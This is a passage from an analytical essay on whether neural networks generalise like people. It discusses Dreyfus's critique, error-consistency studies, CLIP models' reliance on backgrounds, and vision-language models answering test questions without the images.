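Other features may belong to the object in the image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these are small parts of features that people use, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data.

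Buckner suggests a further possibility, that some of these features are artefacts, meaning regular patterns that arise when an instrument processes the world. The mathematics of waves provides one of his examples. A signal that jumps between −1 and 1 is the sum of endlessly many smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

With any finite number of waves, the sum overshoots beside each jump, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding waves makes the overshoot narrower but does not remove it. The overshoot shows exactly where the jump is but gives the wrong height there. It could help someone count heartbeats, but it could seriously mislead someone setting a pacemaker by the voltage. So whether a cue is an error can depend on what it is used for, as it did with pen marks on moles.

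Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle about green and grue. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution made certain similarities stand out to us because following them helped our ancestors survive. But Quine also thought that a mature science would gradually discard this inherited sense of similarity. Some animals and a few people see colours that most of us cannot, so they may see patterns in a bird's plumage that are invisible to the rest of us. Buckner argues that networks might likewise detect real patterns that we miss. His speculative example is protein folding, where the program AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition.

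People can accept a strange generalisation as knowledge, at least in science, if its predictions keep coming true, which partly answers Dreyfus. But the network in the tank story would still have failed the army, which had asked for a tank detector.

To separate artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends training many networks with different designs and settings on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact, but it can still be an unreliable cue, because networks of different designs also learn the same backgrounds. A feature that persisted across designs but failed on pictures from other sources would probably be an accidental cue. If most non-robust features failed in this way, or disappeared whenever the design changed, the case for treating them as discoveries would fail.

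### Understanding that has to be lived

Hubert Dreyfus based his account of commonsense largely on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. His main source, Martin Heidegger, described understanding as growing out of our practical dealings with things that matter to us. Dreyfus (2007) discussed AI that drew on Heidegger in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*.

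The philosopher Philip Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of someone who has only ever eaten apples indoors and has to decide whether apples are edible outdoors. Almost anything the person knows could be relevant. Brey concludes that, on Dreyfus's view, a network would need a humanlike body and something like a childhood to acquire all that knowledge.

Brey himself doubts part of this, because people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason, so abstract thought doesn't seem to require a working body. He finds it more plausible that people need a body to develop intelligence, because children's first words and numbers are tied to things they see and handle. The difference between needing a body to reason and needing one to learn matters more for networks than for people, because anyone can copy a trained network's weights to another computer. Even if some network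 had to learn through a body, its copies would not need one.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) revises the critique for current systems. He grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve, and that modern networks can pick out what is relevant without an endless list of rules. But he argues that they lack what Heidegger called Care, the condition of having something at stake. A network can give one reading of a situation 60% and another 40%, but it can't recognise that a situation calls for a commitment instead of a probability, or question whether its objective is the right one.

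Other phenomenologists are more welcoming to neural networks. In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) object to the common view that networks work by storing internal symbols for outside things, and propose describing networks in terms drawn from lived experience. They aren't surprised that nobody can break a network's operations into clear steps, since we can't do this for many of our own skills.

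The weakness of Shakeri's version is that few observations could refute it, since it grants the engineering success. He describes it as an interpretation, and no score on an outside test would show that a network cares about tanks. But he also says that the absence of Care explains why AI systems can't recognise when they have misunderstood the kind of problem they face, and that claim can be tested. The army's pictures fitted two tasks equally well. A system that noticed this and asked which task its trainers meant, without having learned to ask from human examples, would be evidence against him.

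## Whether networks now generalise as people do

The Dreyfuses' argument implies three testable predictions. If generalising as people do takes a human brain and upbringing, networks without them should make different mistakes from people's. If examples do little to determine the rule a network learns, networks trained on the same examples should disagree about new ones. Adding more examples should not fix either problem.

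How closely networks resemble people depends on what one compares. A network can match people's accuracy but fail on different pictures, or fail on the same pictures for different reasons. Most of the evidence concerns answers and errors, and less of it concerns the representations inside a network or a brain.

### Which pictures people and networks get wrong

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and networks by their error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong more often than chance would produce. Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

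expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An error consistency of 0 means two observers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they get exactly the same pictures wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they agree on 84 pictures, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high, because two observers who each get 95% of the pictures right agree on at least 90% of them even if they share no mistakes.

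The researchers reused the pictures and the human answers from the texture experiment, including those pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They compared ten people with networks trained on ImageNet. One of the networks was CORnet-S, whose design imitates the primate visual system.

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
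| ResNet50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet50 | 0.711 |

All three networks agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, while CORnet-S and ResNet50 agreed with each other more than twice as well as two people did. Results were similar for line drawings. On silhouettes, networks that did better on ImageNet also made errors more like people's, but this was not true for the other altered pictures.

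The result for CORnet-S bears on the Dreyfuses' demand that networks have the brain's architecture. CORnet-S has feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack. It also had the best result on Brain-Score, a benchmark that partly measures how well a network's internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same pictures. Yet its errors were no more like people's than ResNet50's were. The Dreyfuses could fairly answer that CORnet-S copies very little of the brain and nothing of a human life, so the experiment leaves their demand untested.

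Even a high score would not have proved that a network works as people do, because shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps.

### More accurate than people but not more like them

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported a larger experiment in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a darkened laboratory and tested 52 networks on the same pictures. Five of the 17 sets of pictures contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve contained photographs altered in ways such as blurring, rotation, lower contrast or added noise. People saw each picture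 as briefly as in the texture experiment and again chose one of 16 categories.

The table gives the average results for seven of the networks. A vision transformer relates patches of a picture to one another instead of using convolution. BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student are methods for training on very large collections of pictures.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
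|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet50 variant, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

On average, the large vision transformer classified altered pictures more accurately than people did, and Noisy Student was more accurate than people by a wide margin. But Noisy Student's errors resembled people's less than an ordinary ResNet50's did, and hardly more than AlexNet's did, so it does not generalise in the same way as people.

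Part of its advantage may come from the time limit, since people might have scored higher with longer to look. The researchers kept the viewing time short so that people would have to rely on a single pass of visual processing, as most of the networks do.

Training can also make a network more like people but less accurate. One test compared five ResNet50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to fool the network. From the least to the most adversarial training, error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240, and the preference for shape over texture rose too. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, and turning a picture by 90 degrees was enough to cause a 50% drop. Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns that people can't see, which may be why its errors became more like theirs.

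The results behind the averages also differed between sets of pictures. On twelve of the sets, networks were more accurate than people, but the more accurate networks' errors were no more like people's than the other networks' errors were. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and those with conflicting cues), people were more accurate, and a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and an SWSL network were more like those of people than those of standard networks.

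CLIP had the highest error consistency of all 52 networks. It learned from web pictures with text that people had written, so one might suppose that it had picked up human judgements from the text. The researchers tested several explanations:

- The amount of training data is probably not the reason, because Noisy Student had a similar amount. However, a program had generated many of Noisy Student's labels, whereas CLIP's came from the web.
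- Better labels are probably not the reason either. The researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet50 on the new labels, but this did little to change its results.
- Learning from pictures and text together is not enough by itself, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet50 did poorly on most of the altered pictures.

They conclude that the combination of CLIP's training method and its transformer design matters, but they cannot say why. The relabelling experiment does not rule out a contribution from human text, because it passed on only CLIP's choices among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a caption can mention much more than an object's name.

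None of this supports the 1992 article's claim that a network must share the brain's architecture. An article on the experiment in Machine Learning for Science (2022) notes that none of the most successful networks was particularly biologically realistic, and that large training sets helped much more than brain-inspired learning methods. The remaining difference between the networks' errors and people's fits the weaker prediction that networks unlike us will not generalise quite as we do.

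### Comparing like with like

Averages over many image alterations can be misleading, because some alterations leave people guessing. If two people can't agree on what a picture shows, their errors have no shared pattern for a network to match, so Geirhos and colleagues left out the conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went further and sorted the conditions by how hard they were for people. They object that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for a person, who learns from a lifetime of varied experience and not from a fixed training set. Their scale starts from human accuracy p, which they convert to ln(p / (1 − p)) so that differences near 100% count for more:

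difficulty score = (average on altered pictures − average on unaltered pictures) / spread on unaltered pictures

If people get 95% of the unaltered pictures right and 75% of the altered ones, the converted values are 2.94 and 1.10. With a spread of 0.5, the score is (1.10 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.7. A blurred picture and a noisy one with the same score are equally hard for people, even though amounts of blur and noise aren't directly comparable.

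The scores, applied to the answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected, divided the pictures into four groups, from nearly normal to unrecognisable. Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people on both moderately and severely altered pictures. However, error consistency was still higher among people than between people and any kind of network. A Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about the 2021 research, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, also describes the remaining difference as high.

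Xu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts how often two observers who both mislabel a picture give it the same wrong label. On moderately altered pictures, several networks came close to the human level on this measure, though these networks and people failed on different pictures more often than two people would. The paper is inconsistent about whether convolutional networks or vision transformers are more like people. In the abstract, convolutional networks are closer to people on moderately altered pictures and transformers are closer on severely altered ones, but the introduction reverses this.

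The choice of pictures can create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the drop for computer programs was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked. But they had picked the pictures at the exact point where people fail, which guaranteed a large drop for people. When a machine selected the pictures in a later experiment, a network showed a fairly large drop and people showed a small one.

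People and models can also be compared by their descriptions of whole scenes, rather than by their errors on a fixed list of labels. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) used an automatic similarity score to compare people's descriptions of photographs with those of older and newer vision-language models. Model descriptions without errors scored 0.71 on average. Misunderstanding the scene reduced the average to 0.47, but errors of "spatial dependence", which the study links to relying on different parts of the picture from people, reduced it only to 0.56. Spatial dependence was also the only kind of error for which recent multimodal models still showed a significant difference between the study's two collections of photographs. A model can therefore describe a scene much as a person would while relying on different parts of the picture.

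### Whether networks agree with one another

The Dreyfuses doubted that two networks trained on the same cases would agree about new ones. Researchers now call the underlying problem underspecification, because the training pictures and the usual test do not specify which rule the network should learn.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that two convolutional networks shared more of their errors than two people did on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting cues. The highest score for shared errors, 0.793, was between two networks with different connections and very different depths, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. This suggests that underspecification does not leave the outcome to chance, because if it did, different networks should fail on different pictures.

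In their 2021 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues hypothesised that networks agree because they exploit the same shortcuts in the same training pictures. If so, changing the pictures should reduce the agreement more than changing the network. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 with four other networks, including a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles.

| Compared with an ordinary ResNet50 | Sketches | Repainted | Outlines | Silhouettes | Conflicting cues |
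|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer, same training pictures | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same training pictures | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50, repainted training pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

A ResNet50 trained on different pictures agreed less with the ordinary ResNet50 than VGG-16 did, in every column. The gap is small for silhouettes, so training pictures do not fully explain how much networks agree. BagNet-9 can only combine evidence from very small patches, so it cannot learn some of the rules that the other networks can. Its low scores fit the hypothesis that networks agree when they are flexible enough to find the same shortcuts. The researchers treat this hypothesis as a starting point and acknowledge that it may be wrong.

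People and networks share few errors, which counts against the simpler explanation that some pictures are too damaged for any observer to recognise. If that were the explanation, people and networks would also share more errors.

The agreement is far from complete. If two networks each get half of the repainted pictures right, an error consistency of 0.56 means that they are both right or both wrong on 78% of the pictures, and only one is right on the other 22%. The Dreyfuses feared that networks would differ completely. These networks do not, but a user who replaced one with the other would still notice many changed answers.

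The evidence about internal representations is more mixed. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights, often developed substantially different representations. They also cite a finding that networks of many designs, once fitted to brain recordings, predict brain activity about equally well. They leave open why networks can differ substantially inside and still make similar errors. Similar errors therefore don't show that networks represent the world in the same way.

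The Dreyfuses thought that disagreement between networks would leave us no reason to trust any one of them. High agreement brings a problem they did not anticipate, because networks that agree due to a shared shortcut don't independently confirm each other's answers. If three networks each make independent errors on 20% of the pictures, their majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same pictures, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, and the user can't tell from the result that anything is wrong.

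### How far more pictures help

According to the Dreyfuses, no number of examples is enough to determine a single rule. But in practice, more examples can rule out the shortcuts that cause trouble. In the 2021 experiment, the size of the training set affected accuracy on altered pictures more than any other factor the researchers examined.

It is less clear whether larger training sets make networks more like people. Going from 1.3 million to 940 million training pictures raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 55.9% to 67.7%, but its error consistency with people only from 0.208 to 0.211. The variant trained on 14 million pictures reached 0.240. These networks also differ in training method, so the figures do not isolate the effect of size. Across all 52 networks, a statistical analysis linked large training sets to more human-like errors, mostly because of the five sets of pictures on which people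 were more accurate.

As training collections grow, it also becomes harder to know what counts as an outside test. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures it had gathered from the web. Geirhos and colleagues think these probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few with one object's texture on another's shape. A better score on greyscale pictures may then mean only that the network had trained on such pictures. That is good enough for someone who needs a classifier that works on greyscale pictures. It is a weaker answer to the Dreyfuses, because the network may do no better than before under a condition that the larger collection also lacks.

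The tests on altered pictures are also limited because blur and noise make the object harder to see without separating it from its usual background. A network could improve greatly on these tests and still use the background.

### Backgrounds in CLIP models

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined how much CLIP models still rely on backgrounds. A CLIP model can label a picture without further training by measuring how well the picture matches the text of each possible label. The researchers divided the picture into regions that the model itself represents in similar ways, hid one region at a time from it, and measured how far the match fell:

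importance of a region = fall in the match when it is hidden / sum of the falls for all regions

Suppose the match is 0.30 for the whole picture, 0.22 with the animal hidden, 0.26 with the water hidden and 0.30 with the sky hidden. The match falls by 0.08, 0.04 and 0, so the animal has two thirds of the importance and the water one third. For each mistake, the researchers compared the important regions with an automatically generated outline of the object. They called the mistake background-driven if the regions important to the wrong answer lay mainly outside the object.

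They applied this first to CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs that other researchers had built to test CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. It has an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is meant to show animals in unusual surroundings. A standard CLIP model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the mistakes on the easy set and 7.26% of those on the hard set were background-driven, so backgrounds explain little of the difference. In many of the other mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

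Agarwal and colleagues call the two shares nearly identical. The hard set has more mistakes, however, so background-driven mistakes rise from about 2.0% of all pictures to about 3.4%. This relative increase is large but accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. Selection is also a problem, as in the experiment with cropped photographs. According to the paper, CounterAnimal divides its pictures by CLIP's own accuracy, so some of the gap would appear whatever the cause.

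However, their measure may miss part of the background's effect. Suppose a forest normally raises the score for "jaguar". If a jaguar stands somewhere else, it loses that support, and the model may choose "cheetah" because of the animal's spotted coat. The important region for "cheetah" is then the animal, so the measure counts the mistake as a confusion of similar animals, even though the model would have been right with the usual background.

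The researchers built a collection called COVAR to vary backgrounds on purpose. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 further versions of each, for example with a smaller object or a new viewpoint. The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Editing can lower accuracy by itself, as Xiao and colleagues' pasted objects showed, so the new backgrounds probably account for only part of the drop.

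The researchers tested 18 CLIP-type models. For five of them, the table shows background-driven mistakes as a share of all pictures. This share is the model's error rate multiplied by the fraction of its errors that were background-driven.

| Model and training collection | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven mistakes | Accuracy, small objects | Background-driven mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
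| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 29.8% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| ViT-SO-SigLIP2, WebLI | 63.3% | 9.3% | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 18.5% |

The last model, the most accurate of the 18, made fewer background-driven mistakes than the small OpenAI model. The background still misled it on more than one picture in 20, and on nearly one in five when the object was small. SigLIP2 was almost as accurate but made more background-driven mistakes, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee less reliance on the background.

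Agarwal and colleagues suggest that carefully selected training data reduces this reliance, but their figures support this only weakly. In models of the ViT-L/14 design, backgrounds drove 15.7% of mistakes with each of two filtered collections, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. In the smaller ViT-B/32, they drove 23.6% with one of the filtered collections and 14.0% with OpenAI's data.

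These results are good evidence that models still use the background as a cue after web-scale training. They don't show that people would do better, since the comparison covers only models. A person who had to name a tiny object on a beach might also use the background to guess.

### Answers without the picture

Unlike older classifiers, chatbots that accept images have learned from huge amounts of text. That text might supply some of the commonsense that the Dreyfuses found missing, but it can also let a model answer a question about a picture without using the picture.

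In *MMGist* (June 2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues measured how often vision-language models can answer test questions without seeing the images. They gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used tests, and collected eight answers to each question from each model. The models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects.

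Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a guess among four options is right 25% of the time. According to Yuan and colleagues, the wording of a question or its options may also give the answer away, or the model may have learned the fact that the picture illustrates in training. For example, a model may not need the diagram to answer a question about a food chain. The researchers discarded questions that the models got right without the picture more than 50% of the time, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total.

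World knowledge of this kind fits the definition of a shortcut, because it correlates with the right answer in the test but fails when a diagram shows something unusual, such as an invented food chain. A model that relied on it would be using commonsense much as the photographers in the tank story did, by assuming that the case in front of it was normal.

But a model that can answer without the picture may still use the picture when it has one, just as a classifier that can recognise objects from backgrounds alone may still use the object when it is visible. The questions that remained after filtering are also a poor guide to how often models rely on text in general. The best of 27 models on them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.8% in June 2026, and GPT-5 scored 51.4%. The researchers had also removed questions that nearly all models answered correctly with the picture, so the low scores partly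 reflect this selection.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, reports a very different figure. It used 540 pictures from 21 existing tests, including AI2D. Six fairly small models with public weights answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the picture, but only 5–9% without it. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models presumably had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. If so, much of the difference between the two papers may come from the answer options, which can let a model rule out implausible answers, though the papers also tested different models.

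Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about the same pictures. They gave it the original question as a starting point for some, and only the picture for others. All 11 models in the study did worst on the questions written from the picture alone.

| Model | Original questions | Questions written from the picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% |
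| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% |

The paper presents the drop as a sign that models lean on the text of a question, but its own test without pictures makes this doubtful. The small models could answer hardly any of the original questions from the text, so the text alone can't explain their higher scores on those questions. The new questions may simply have been harder. Another language model rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini had supplied. The paper also states that the scores of models with public weights fell the most, but one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, had the best score on the hardest questions.

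The text may still influence answers when combined with the picture, for example when a blurred word on a sign could be read in two ways and the question makes one more likely. Neither experiment tests this directly. A better test would ask the same question about two pictures, one with an expected answer and one with a surprising answer. A model that relied on world knowledge would get the first right and the second wrong.

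Singla and colleagues also further trained a small Qwen model on 440 of the pictures, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose on all four kinds of new question and on a separate set of pictures from other sources. They take this as evidence that training can reduce reliance on text. The improvement on unfamiliar pictures is encouraging, but accuracy would also rise if the model had only become better at reading pictures.
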